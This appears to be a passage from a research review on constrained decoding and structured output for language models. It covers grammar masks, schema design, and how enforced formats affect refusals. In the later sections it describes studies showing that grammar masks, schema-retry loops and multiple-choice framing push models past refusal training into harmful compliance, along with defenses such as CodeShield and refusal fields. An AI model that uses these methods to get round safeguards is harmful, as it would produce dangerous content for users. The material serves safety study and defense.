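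On 28 tasks from real GitHub projects, the mask raised accuracy by an average of 69% in relative terms when the model had to find the endpoint, but 6 of the 23 models did worse with it. All the open models were older and had no chat training. Code Llama 70B did best of them with the mask, producing a correct call in 50% of the main tasks, up from 30% without it, while GPT-4o reached 58% without a mask. Current models would probably make fewer errors of every kind, so the direction of the changes in the table matters more than the exact shares.

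### Constraints that exclude valid programs

The API mask reflected the real service closely. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of constraints that are narrower than the language they are meant to enforce. They call a constraint complete if it permits every valid program and sound if it permits only valid programs.

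Their first test used a constraint that Mündler and colleagues published in 2025 for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare the type of each value. As the model writes, the constraint checks each partial program and blocks tokens that cannot lead to a correctly typed one. But it does not support some common features, including imports, user-defined types and calls to functions defined later in the program.

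Biagiola and colleagues ran six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on the 159 problems of the HumanEval benchmark, ten times at each of three temperatures. They also ran the weakest and strongest of the six on the 390 problems of MBPP. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests. The constraint often helped weaker models write programs that compiled, but in almost every setting the models wrote correct programs more often without it. At the lowest temperature, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model solved 35.7% without it and 32.0% with it.

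One problem was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the constraint, the Gemma model called a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defined it further down, which is valid TypeScript. The constraint blocked the name because the function did not exist yet. After the model wrote "is", the constraint led it to the built-in function `isNaN`, which checks whether a value is not a number. The program still compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution caused the model to loop until it reached the time or token limit.

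The constraint would have rejected many programs that compile. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 such programs that the Gemma model had written without the constraint, and the constraint's own type checker rejected 982 of them (23%).

They also tried to adapt the models to the constraint with reinforcement learning, rewarding every program that the checker accepted. This raised the constrained Qwen model's HumanEval score from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it scored without the constraint after the same training. For the Gemma model, training to satisfy the flawed constraint almost closed the gap, but mainly by lowering the unconstrained score to 32.8%.

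Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, to separate the effect of masking from the effect of missing features. They wrote a complete grammar for it and then narrower versions, each of which removed one feature without making any data impossible to express. The table shows how often each model's output exactly matched the reference answer on 100 tasks.

| Grammar | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
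|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Space before the equals sign forbidden | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar greatly improved the results of the smallest model, which had made syntax errors in about 40% of its unmasked outputs. It didn't help the largest model, which almost never made syntax errors. But when the grammar forbade a single optional space, the largest model ran out of time or tokens in 97% of its attempts. It had learned to write `key = value`, and the mask blocked its usual continuation every time.

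Some files were invalid even with the complete grammar, because a context-free grammar cannot prevent duplicate keys. Without the mask, the Qwen2.5 model produced 102 invalid files out of 1,000, 66 of which had duplicate keys. With the mask, 6.6% of its files were still invalid, as expected if masking had removed every other error.

Biagiola and colleagues recommend that designers put soundness before completeness, because only a sound constraint guarantees valid output. Their results suggest the opposite priority when a developer can run a compiler or validator on the output. The validator catches invalid outputs that a loose constraint lets through, but it can't recover correct programs that a narrow constraint kept the model from writing.

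### How much room there is for a mask

A complete grammar can raise accuracy only if the model makes syntax errors without it, and how many it makes depends on the format. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models on 18 formats, from JSON to drawings and diagrams. The models received only a format instruction in the prompt, with no masking, so the results measure what models can do without a constraint.

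The benchmark has 2,035 examples, in which the model either generates a file from a description or converts a file from one format to another. For text formats such as JSON, 20% of the score is for valid syntax and 80% is for having the required elements in the right places. In one example, the model has to invent a description of a scientific article. The scorer checks for a title, the first author's name, the second author's affiliation and so on, so an implausible title would earn the same score as a good one.

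For formats that produce an image or a web page, 20% of the score depends on whether the code runs, 10% on keywords and 70% on questions that a second model answers about the picture. A web page that displays without errors but contains nothing the user asked for would score about 20%.

Most models scored above 90% when generating JSON, YAML, CSV, HTML and Markdown, so a mask would have had little syntax to correct. These tasks were simple, however, and Geng and colleagues found far more format errors on schemas with dozens of fields. TOML was much harder, and in one set of runs the open models averaged only 8.6% on it. Valid syntax alone is worth 20 points, so at most 43% of those files can have been valid, and a mask would have had much more to correct. This fits the large gain of the small Gemma model in the tests by Biagiola and colleagues.

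A grammar can correct less in visual formats than in text formats. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on generating text formats and 65.4% on visual ones. The published averages do not separate code that failed to run from code that drew the wrong thing, so they do not show how much of the gap a mask could close. But no grammar for SVG, a common format for drawings, can ensure that a circle is in the right place.

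The small model Phi-3-mini made errors of both syntax and structure. When it converted TOML to YAML, it often put a stray character in the marker that ended its output, which a mask could have prevented. When it converted CSV tables to JSON, it failed to reproduce the nesting of items. A mask that only enforces valid JSON would have allowed this error. A full schema could have forced the right nesting, but the model might still have put the wrong items inside it.

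### Fields for information that is missing

These experiments provide less evidence about invented entries than about any other error. Neither Chavan nor Maninger and colleagues varied whether a field was required, optional or nullable, so their results do not show how often models invent values for required fields. The example of the missing dose showed how a mask can cause this, but its probabilities were made up for illustration.

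The empty email is the nearest case in the experiments. The schema required a body, and the model filled it with valid text that had no content. It is not a clean example of an invented fact, because the user had asked for an email and a better model could have written one.

There is also indirect evidence about optional fields. Maninger and colleagues added documentation for five likely endpoints to the prompt, which helped models find the right endpoint but also led most of them to add arguments that the task did not need. Models often used Asana's `opt_pretty`, an optional debugging argument that makes responses easier to read. Every endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in the documentation for each one. The mask could not remove such arguments because the API permits them. When the prompt already gave the right endpoint, adding documentation to the mask lowered average accuracy by 14%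 relative to the mask alone.

This effect came from the prompt rather than the mask, and an unnecessary debugging option is less serious than a false date. Still, the effect suggests that models treat a list of possible fields partly as a list of fields to fill in. A developer who follows the usual advice to describe the schema in the prompt may encourage the same behaviour.

An experimenter could measure invented values by deleting known facts from a set of documents. The same model, given the same prompt, would then fill in a version of the schema with a required field, one with a nullable field and one that permits the value "unknown". The experiment would also need intact documents, because a model that may write null could do so even when the answer is there. Most users would not benefit from a schema that replaced ten invented dates with fifty missing ones.

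The problem is probably worst for numbers, dates and closed lists. A field that accepts any text leaves room for "not stated", even if the developer did not plan for it. When a developer changes a price field from text to a number, as in Chavan's receipt task, prices no longer appear in quotation marks, but the model also loses its only way to indicate that a price is illegible. A field that accepts either a number or null fixes the quotation marks and still leaves a way to mark illegible prices.

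### Choosing a schema

The best-supported choice is to give fields exact types and to list the permitted values when the developer knows all of them. This applies especially to function names and endpoints, where any name outside the list is certainly wrong. The list should come from the receiving service's specification, and the developer has to update it when the service changes. A mask that blocks a nonexistent function can lead the model to choose a real function that is wrong for the request, so the program still needs to check that the choice is suitable.

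Before using a constraint, a developer should test it on outputs known to be correct. Biagiola and colleagues used programs the model had written without the constraint, so their test covered the style the model prefers. A constraint that rejects many correct outputs, as theirs rejected 23%, is too narrow and should permit harmless variations such as optional spaces. Rules that a grammar cannot express, such as the ban on duplicate keys, belong in a validator that checks the finished output.

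A schema should include only the optional fields the task may need, although the evidence for this comes from documentation in the prompt. It should set a minimum number of list items only if every request needs that many. If the schema in Chavan's email task had required two function calls, it would have forced an unnecessary call whenever the user asked only for a search.

A field should be required only if every input contains the information or the field also accepts null or "unknown". This recommendation is based on how masks work, not on a measured reduction in invented values, but the change is easy to make. The developer should also explain the extra value in the prompt and test the schema on inputs that lack the information and inputs that contain it.

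## How a model can refuse when its format is enforced

A model can use a null field to report missing information, but it needs a different way to refuse a harmful request. A program can ask the user for a missing date, whereas it should stop if the model declines to write malware, which it can do only if the refusal arrives in a form it recognizes. A developer who designs a schema for ordinary requests can easily forget to include a way to refuse.

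### Why the trained refusal disappears

Refusal training mostly teaches models to write sentences such as "I cannot assist with that". Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, explain the conflict in terms of two sets. Let R be the set of refusals in natural language and L, again, the set of outputs that the grammar permits. If the two sets have no member in common, then

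`q(y) = 0` for every refusal y in R

because masking gives zero probability to everything outside L. This holds even if training has raised the unmasked probability of a refusal to 99.9%.

The mask doesn't change the model's weights, so the model refuses again once the mask is off. While the mask is on, the model has to start a record even if it was about to refuse, and everything it writes next continues that record. If the model's refusal training included few records, that training has less influence on what it writes inside one. The model may still avoid harm, for example by leaving a list of instructions empty.

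R and L often overlap a little. For example, a valid Python program can consist of a single comment that declines the request. Python's grammar also permits "I", the first word of many refusals, because "I" is a valid variable name, but it blocks "I cannot". A model under this grammar could refuse in a comment, but it would have to depart from the refusal sentences it learned.

Even without a mask, a program can also override refusals if it checks each output against a schema and retries when the check fails, because it treats a refusal as a format error. A model that refuses 90% of the time, independently at each attempt, has a 65% chance of complying at least once in ten attempts. A program should therefore check for a refusal before retrying.

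### Text fields and fixed lists

A model can write a refusal in a schema's free-text field. In one of OpenAI's examples, a mathematics tutor returns a list of steps and a final answer, both as text. The model could leave the list empty and write its refusal as the final answer. The output would still match the schema, and a student would understand the refusal.

A program might not recognize a refusal written in a text field. One OpenAI schema describes a web page, with text fields for button labels and headers, so a refusal there would become part of the page. A developer could search the text for phrases like "I'm sorry", but a model that drafts replies to customers also uses that phrase when it isn't refusing. If the schema also requires a number, the model has to supply one even when it refuses in a text field.

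A list of fixed values may leave no room for a refusal. *Jev means structured output is interesting again* (Goedecke, 2026) describes a fast way to get a choice from an ordinary language model. The program writes the opening of the record, and the model generates a single token, restricted to the options on the list. The model can refuse only if one of those options expresses a refusal.

Developers often add an option such as "other" for inputs that fit none of the categories. A model might choose it to avoid a harmful answer, but the program then can't distinguish a refusal from an input that didn't match. Null values have the same problem. OpenAI's schema for meeting notes allows null for the due date and the owner if the notes don't mention them. The model can therefore leave those two fields empty, but the schema gives it no way to decline the whole task.

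### Giving the refusal a place

A developer can include a refusal option in the schema. The record might begin with a status field that permits "completed" or "refused". The schema then requires only a reason if the status is "refused", or the usual data if it is "completed". The program reads the status first, so it doesn't have to interpret any prose to detect a refusal.

The status should come before the data, because the model generates fields in order. If it came last, the model could write harmful content and then label it "refused". As with null, the prompt should explain when to use "refused", because the mask still blocks a refusal in prose. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to refusing in prose, 0.02 to a record marked "refused" and 0.03 to one marked "completed". Once the mask rules out prose, the model would still comply 60% of the time. The benefit therefore depends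 on how often a particular model chooses "refused" when it would otherwise have refused in prose, which a developer has to measure.

This design suits applications where the developer writes the schema and a member of the public writes the request. It offers no protection when one person writes both, because that person can leave the refusal option out of the schema.

In August 2024, OpenAI introduced a refusal field that does not depend on the developer's schema. The response contains either a record or a refusal in this separate field, and OpenAI's sample code prints the refusal if there is no parsed record. The announcement describes the field as a string in one passage and a true-or-false value in another, but the sample response contains a string.

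OpenAI's announcement explains how a developer can detect a refusal but not how the model can produce one despite the mask. The system might include a hidden alternative in the grammar, let the model choose between refusing and answering before the mask starts, or use a separate classifier. The sample response lists 11 output tokens for its one-sentence refusal, about the length of the sentence, which suggests that the model wrote it and that the server did not insert a fixed message. Without knowing the mechanism, outsiders can't tell whether a model refuses as often with a schema as in chat unless they send the same requests both ways and compare the results.

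A refusal field for JSON schemas doesn't guarantee the same protection under other constraints. OpenAI also lets developers constrain GPT-5's output with a grammar. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini harmful requests with a grammar for code, both models often wrote a placeholder statement that does nothing. This suggests that the models were avoiding harmful output within the code format, and either had no separate way to refuse or didn't use it.

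An API can also signal a refusal through a stop reason, a short code for why generation ended. Anthropic's API has a stop reason for refusals, and Google's has one for output it stops on safety grounds. The code is outside the record, so it doesn't have to satisfy the schema. But in OpenAI's sample refusal, the stop reason is "stop", the same code used for a completed answer. A program that checked only the stop reason would miss the refusal and might crash when it looked for the record.

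A separate filter can check the request before the main model runs, or check the record afterwards. The mask limits only what the main model can write, so it doesn't weaken the filter. Zhang and colleagues exclude filters from their scenario because they add a delay and because people who run a model themselves can leave them out. The second reason is stronger, because the delay may be small if a server runs the filter while the main model is writing and holds back the answer until the check has finished.

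Open-source servers such as vLLM and SGLang let whoever runs them make these decisions. They enforce the schema or grammar supplied with a request, so the model can output a refusal only if that schema or grammar permits it. Structural tags are an exception, because the model can decline in prose without opening a tag. Someone who wants to prevent refusals can use a stricter constraint.

| Design | Where the refusal appears | Who can remove it |
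|---|---|---|
| Refusal value in the schema | Inside the record | Whoever writes the schema |
| Separate refusal field | Beside the record | The provider |
| Stop reason | In the code that explains why generation ended | The provider |
| Separate filter | In the filter's verdict | Whoever runs the server |
| Open-source server with a user's grammar | Only where the grammar permits it | Whoever writes the grammar |

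### Jev, a model without text output

Jev, which the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, returns only structured output. A program sends it data and a set of questions, and Jev returns values the program can act on. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. A "choice" selects an option from a list, a "score" rates the data on a scale, and a "noul" gives the probability that a statement is true. Choices and scores come with a probability for each option and an overall confidence value. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, version 1.14 added a fourth type, for which Jev returns the coordinates of a rectangle around an object in an image.

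The return values in TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* do not include a refusal. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe founder Almeida (2026) mentions refusals among the things a text model might return, and contrasts text with Jev's predefined values.

Developers can themselves add an option for inputs that don't clearly fit the others. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts enquiries from sponsors into developer tools, courses and "unrelated". Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives an example that asks whether a customer wants a refund or store credit and includes the option "unclear". The program might also go ahead only if the confidence is above 85% and otherwise ask the customer.

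Both mechanisms are forms of abstention, because they handle irrelevant or ambiguous inputs. A model can be certain of the answer to a question it shouldn't answer, and a confidence threshold would let that answer through. TypeSafe trains Jev to give calibrated probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are right. That goal rewards accuracy but doesn't reward a model for declining to answer.

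A model that writes no text, such as Jev, cannot produce malware or instructions for a weapon, but it could cause harm through the decisions a program bases on its answers. A landlord's program could ask Jev to guess each applicant's religion and reject some applicants because of it. A chat model might decline to guess. A developer could add an answer for Jev to choose when a question is inappropriate, but this landlord would have no reason to. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that TypeSafe has published no model card, the document that usually describes a model's training and safety tests. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the company considered such questions.

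Almeida also suggests using Jev as a guardrail that checks the prompts and outputs of other models. TypeSafe gives Jev's response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds, which would weaken the objection that filters are too slow. The fixed format suits this job because a filter only has to return a verdict, and the program can then issue the refusal. But Tom's Hardware notes that Jev can misclassify requests and is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so a developer would need to test it on the requests it is supposed to catch.

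### Training for safe answers inside the format

All the designs in the table depend on someone who controls the schema or the server and wants the model to be able to refuse. A model's developer loses that control once other people run the model on their own machines. The developer can instead train the model to behave safely even when it cannot refuse in prose.

Zhang and colleagues found that enforcing an ordinary programming-language grammar made a range of models comply with harmful requests more often. They attribute this to refusal training that covers natural language but not code. Their remedy, CodeShield, teaches a model what to write when only code is permitted. For a harmful request, it ranks a refusal in prose first, harmless code second, and harmful code last.

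Zhang and colleagues take the harmless code, which they call "honeypot code", at random from a large public collection of programming examples. It is unrelated to the request, so the model might answer a request for malware with a function that sorts a list. They use varied code because a grammar can exclude any single fixed response, such as a comment that declines or the placeholder that the GPT-5 models used. A grammar that excluded a wide variety of ordinary code would also exclude much of what a harmful program needs.

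CodeShield uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method based on pairs of responses to the same request. For a request p, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training minimizes

`loss = −log σ( s(p, y⁺) − s(p, y⁻) )`, where `s(p, y) = β · log( P_new(y | p) / P_old(y | p) )`

P_old is the model before training and P_new is the model during training. The constant β sets the scale, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to its starting point, than the rejected one. In one set of pairs, refusals are preferred to harmless code, and in the other, harmless code is preferred to harmful code.

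An invented example shows why the second set of pairs matters. Suppose ordinary refusal training leaves a model that refuses 95% of the time, writes harmful code 4.5% of the time and writes harmless code 0.5% of the time. This model looks fairly safe in chat, but if a grammar excludes refusals and the remaining answers keep their relative probabilities, 90% of its outputs are harmful. Suppose CodeShield gives another model the same 95% refusal rate, but with 4.5% harmless code and 0.5% harmful code. Under the same grammar, only 10% of its outputs are harmful. Without a grammar, the two models refuse equally often, so a test in chat would hardly distinguish them.

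### How well CodeShield worked

Zhang and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to expand 744 harmful coding requests from an existing safety dataset to 2,000. For each request, they combined a refusal and a harmful answer with five pieces of unrelated code, which produced 20,000 preference pairs. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve their general coding ability.

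The comparison model received refusal-only training with the same data and settings. In this training, a refusal is always the preferred response and harmful code is always the rejected one. The researchers then tested three models on 502 harmful requests from two benchmarks, with and without a Python grammar, and repeated each test three times. A judge model classified each answer as harmful or harmless. The table's last column gives the share of ordinary programming problems that a model solved at the first attempt, averaged over HumanEval and MBPP.

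| Model | Training | Harmful compliance, no grammar | Harmful compliance, with grammar | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Original | 28.4% | 83.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refusal-only | 5.4% | 77.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeShield | 2.1% | 5.6% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 71.9% | 84.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal-only | 34.3% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
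| Qwen2.5-7B | CodeShield | 22.6% | 5.6% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 54.5% | 66.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal-only | 9.5% | 46.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | CodeShield | 4.8% | 7.9% | 46.9% |

The two kinds of training differed most clearly on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Refusal-only training made the model much safer without the grammar but barely changed its behaviour when the grammar was enforced. CodeShield reduced harmful compliance to a few percent in both settings. The results were similar on a stricter measure, which counts only code that carries out the harmful request. With the grammar enforced, that rate was 45.0% after refusal-only training and 2.8% after CodeShield.

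Refusal-only training still reduced harmful compliance under the grammar, from 84.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.7% to 46.6% for Llama 3 8B. Teaching a model to reject harmful code apparently carried over partly to answers in which it could not refuse, but the size of this effect varied greatly between models.

After CodeShield training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests without the grammar and 5.6% with it, so enforcing the format unexpectedly made the model safer, possibly because the harmful examples in the training data consisted only of code. The training may have had less effect on answers that mix code with explanations, which the model can write when there is no grammar.

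Human reviewers agreed with the judge model on 87% of a sample of 100 answers. That agreement is high enough to establish the gap between 77.4% and 5.6%, but judging errors could account for a difference of two or three points between low rates.

The effect on coding ability varied by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost less than 2 points, while Llama 3 8B lost almost 7. Qwen2.5-7B improved on average, but only because it gained 7.5 points on MBPP, where the original model had done badly. It lost 3 points on HumanEval. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gains to the 40,000 ordinary tasks. Every model scored lower on coding after refusal-only training than after CodeShield, so most of the loss is probably not due to the harmless code.

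These benchmarks contain ordinary programming problems, so they would not detect a loss of usefulness in legitimate security work. Users could also find that loss hard to notice. When a model wrongly treats a request as harmful, it normally refuses, and the user can rephrase the request. Under a grammar, a model with CodeShield training may instead return valid code for an unrelated task, with no sign to the user, or to a program that runs the code automatically, that it has declined. A developer who controls the grammar should therefore still provide an explicit refusal value.

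Zhang and colleagues also tested CodeShield against an attack designed with knowledge of the defense, in which a second model revised the grammar over up to ten rounds to try to exclude the harmless answers. Harmful compliance remained between about 4% and 13%, depending on the model and benchmark. This supports the decision to train on varied code, although a stronger attack might succeed more often.

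The main limitation is that the tests were narrow. The three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the comparison with refusal-only training used only a Python grammar. Zhang and colleagues did not test CodeShield with JSON schemas or multiple-choice lists. Training could teach a model to write a refusal in a text field, but it cannot help when the model must choose from a list on which every value is harmful. Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it as well as constrain its output. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that fine-tuning on harmful data weakens refusal training, but their own tests do not show whether CodeShield would remain effective after such fine-tuning.

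## Whether restricted answer formats raise harmful compliance

A model restricted to a code grammar can still write harmless programs, but a model restricted to a list of options may have no harmless option to choose. Researchers have mostly tested such lists by changing the prompt and the listed answers without applying a mask, so the models could still refuse in prose. The results therefore show whether models tend to refuse when the prompt asks for a choice, whereas a mask can make them unable to refuse.

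### Harmful questions with only harmful answers

*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful question still refuse when it is posed as multiple choice. Annotators wrote 300 questions in Chinese, which were then translated into English. Each question asks how to do something harmful and lists four harmful answers. There are 60 questions each on public disorder, deceiving institutions, violence, fraud and invasion of privacy.

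Chen and colleagues put every question to 14 models in seven formats, ranging from an open question to a required choice. The fifth format also asks for reasons, and the last two ask for increasing practical detail. They ran one model both with and without its thinking mode, so the averages cover 15 settings. They changed only the prompt and the listed answers and did not mask any tokens.

The study measures harmful compliance in two ways. The broad rate counts answers that choose, prefer or justify a harmful option and contain more than a single letter. The severe rate counts only answers with executable steps, concrete procedures or information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out.

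| Format | Average severe rate, Chinese | Average severe rate, English |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Options listed | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Options listed and labelled as multiple choice | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| Choice required | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| Choice and reasons required | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| More detail required | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| Most detail required | 31.6% | 44.1% |

(Chen and colleagues give the averages for the first, fifth and last rows. The others follow from their results for each model.)

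The severe rate rose about tenfold from the open question to the choice with reasons. Models differed very widely, for example in their severe rates in English.

| Model | Open question | Choice and reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% | 72.3% |
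| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.7% | 91.7% |

DeepSeek V3.2 looks about as safe as GPT-4o on open questions, but it gave severe answers nearly three times as often when required to choose from a set of options. A developer who tested the two models only in chat would miss this difference. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 show that requiring a choice does not defeat refusal training in every model, at least on these questions.

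For the broad rate, GPT-4o judged each answer three times with differently worded instructions, and three of the researchers settled any disagreements. For the severe rate, it used one set of instructions, which were looser than the definition because a logical reason for choosing a harmful option was enough. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 answers using the stricter definition, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's severe labels matched theirs 92.7% of the time, so the looser wording probably did not inflate the rates much. An error of a few points would still matter for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose rates are only a few percent.

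### Why more demands could mean less compliance

Asking for practical detail lowered the severe rate, even though such a prompt asks for more harmful content. Nearly all of the drop in Chinese came with the first request for a procedure, while the drop in English was smaller and more gradual. The rate may have dropped because a request for a procedure resembles the direct questions in refusal training more closely than a quiz does.

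The size of the drop varied widely. Between the fifth format and the last, Llama 3.1 8B's severe rate in Chinese fell from 70.3% to 6.3%, while DeepSeek V3.2's rate in English fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. The formats also differ in wording, length and how strictly they require an answer, so the experiment does not isolate what restored the refusals.

Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 write 300 more questions each, in Chinese. Compliance was much higher on these than on the human-written questions, and it usually stayed high when the prompt asked for detail. With reasons required, Claude Sonnet 4's broad rate was 5.7% on the human-written questions and 99.7% on GPT-5's. GPT-5's rate rose from 1.7% on the human-written questions to 82.7% on those it had written.

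These figures are less alarming than they look. Claude Sonnet 4 already had a broad rate of 91.3% on GPT-5's questions when the prompt listed the options without demanding a choice. This suggests that many of the questions were not obviously harmful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may have contributed. They did not measure severity on the model-written questions, so it is unclear how much harmful help the answers contained.

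### How much help a choice gives

Someone who asks a model to choose among four harmful options has already written those options. If the model returns one letter, they learn only which option it ranks first, at most two bits of information. A high compliance rate on such questions could therefore consist mostly of answers that give no practical help.

The severity results largely rule this out for the human-written questions. When the prompt required reasons, about 95% of the Chinese answers that counted under the broad measure also counted as severe, as did about 93% of the English ones. When the prompt required a choice but no reasons, about a third of all answers were still severe, because the models gave reasons anyway.

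The objection is stronger against one of the follow-up tests. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to give only its choice, and its broad rate barely changed (30.0%, compared with 31.0% with reasons). If GPT-4o followed this instruction, its answers were close to the bare letters that the definition excludes, and the judge may have counted the choice itself. Chen and colleagues give no severe rate for this test, so it is weak evidence of harmful help.

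In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the harmful questions and the prompt but replaced the four answers with plausible harmless ones. The severe rates of four models fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to 2.0% or less. The models still chose an option in most cases, so requiring a choice was not enough to produce harmful content. The harmless options also gave the models a safe way to answer, which may be the main reason for the drop.

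An answer that GPT-4o rates as severe may be less useful to a criminal than a full set of instructions, since an explanation of why one option works better than another can meet its criteria. Still, the same models refused to give such an explanation when asked the open question. The risk is greatest when a user can supply the options and the output has room for text. The study gives little reason to expect harmful text from an application where the developer writes a short list of harmless categories.

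### Adding a way to refuse

Chen and colleagues tested a multiple-choice equivalent of the schema refusal value recommended in the previous section by adding a fifth option for declining to answer. The table gives the broad rates in English, with reasons required.

| Model | Four harmful options | Refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
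| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Adding one more answer option removed most of the harmful compliance in five of the six models. This suggests that these models can identify the request as harmful and need only a permitted answer that indicates this.

Llama 3.1 8B chose the refusal option in only 2.0% of cases. It refused in its own words in another 33.3%, which a mask would have blocked. If the remaining answers kept their relative shares under a mask, 97% of outputs would be harmful even with the refusal option available, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

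A general system prompt instruction to put safety and ethics first lowered GPT-4o's rate from 34.3% to 1.3%, as much as the refusal option did. Chen and colleagues report this test only for GPT-4o. The instruction also works only if whoever controls the system prompt chooses to include it.

As a third remedy, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the refusal option had failed to help. They first trained it only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, but it then refused harmless ones too, apparently because it had learned to reject the format. They next trained it on 210 harmful questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format.

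The second attempt lowered the broad rate from 65.0% to 0.0% on 60 new harmful questions in Chinese. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%, a difference of four questions. The result is encouraging, but with only 60 harmful questions, a true rate of up to about 5% could still produce no failures, and the test used the same format as the training. Like CodeShield, the method requires its users to anticipate the format of a harmful request.

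### What changes inside the model

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They used WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a standard benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones.

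Llama and Qwen received each question both as multiple choice, with an instruction to reply with one letter, and as an open question, which was repeated 10 times for Llama and 8 times for Qwen. Llama refused in about 10% of its responses to the open questions, and Qwen in just over 1%. In the multiple-choice form, refusals almost disappeared, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time in open form. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused. A good score on such a multiple-choice test therefore shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether it would share it on request.

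There was no mask. Epifantsev and colleagues took the most probable token from the whole vocabulary, so either model could have begun a refusal.

To see when the answer forms, they used the tuned lens, which estimates the model's next token from its internal state after each layer of processing. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. On open questions, the probability of "I", which begins almost all of Llama's refusals, grew gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero at every layer.

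A second measurement compared the model's internal state with a pattern associated with refusal. If h is the list of numbers that represents the state at one layer, the refusal direction is

`r = (average h over refused prompts) − (average h over answered prompts)`

and the cosine similarity between h and r is higher the more closely the two point the same way. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open version and about 0.035 for the multiple-choice version. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and a set of clearly harmful ones about 0.34. By this measure, a hazardous question in multiple-choice form looks almost like a harmless one. In Qwen, the differences pointed the same way but were small and noisy.

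Both measurements are correlations. To test for a cause, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled up to ten of Llama's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. They picked the heads that contributed most to the answer letters. With ten disabled, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen, disabling heads did not bring refusals back.

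This supports a modest causal claim about Llama. The model still chose the correct letter about 13 times as often as it began with "I". The result also has a simpler explanation than a suppressed refusal process. Token probabilities must add up to 1, so removing the components that promote the letters raises the probability of every other token, including "I". The random heads don't rule this out, because they weren't promoting the letters. Most of the selected heads are also in the last quarter of the model, well after the jump in layers 15 to 18.

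Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when they were multiple-choice, the probability of "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter lowered that probability to about 0.05, and this held for all three wordings tested and wherever the instruction appeared in the prompt. Adding a sentence that only introduced a multiple-choice question had little effect.

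Chen and colleagues' averages fit this pattern, since listing the options raised harmful compliance far less than requiring a choice. The finding also indicates that a mask would matter most when the prompt contains only the question and its options. Llama was about as likely as not to begin a refusal in that case, and a mask that permits only the four answer letters would block it. When the prompt also includes the one-letter instruction, refusal has almost disappeared already, so a mask would change little.

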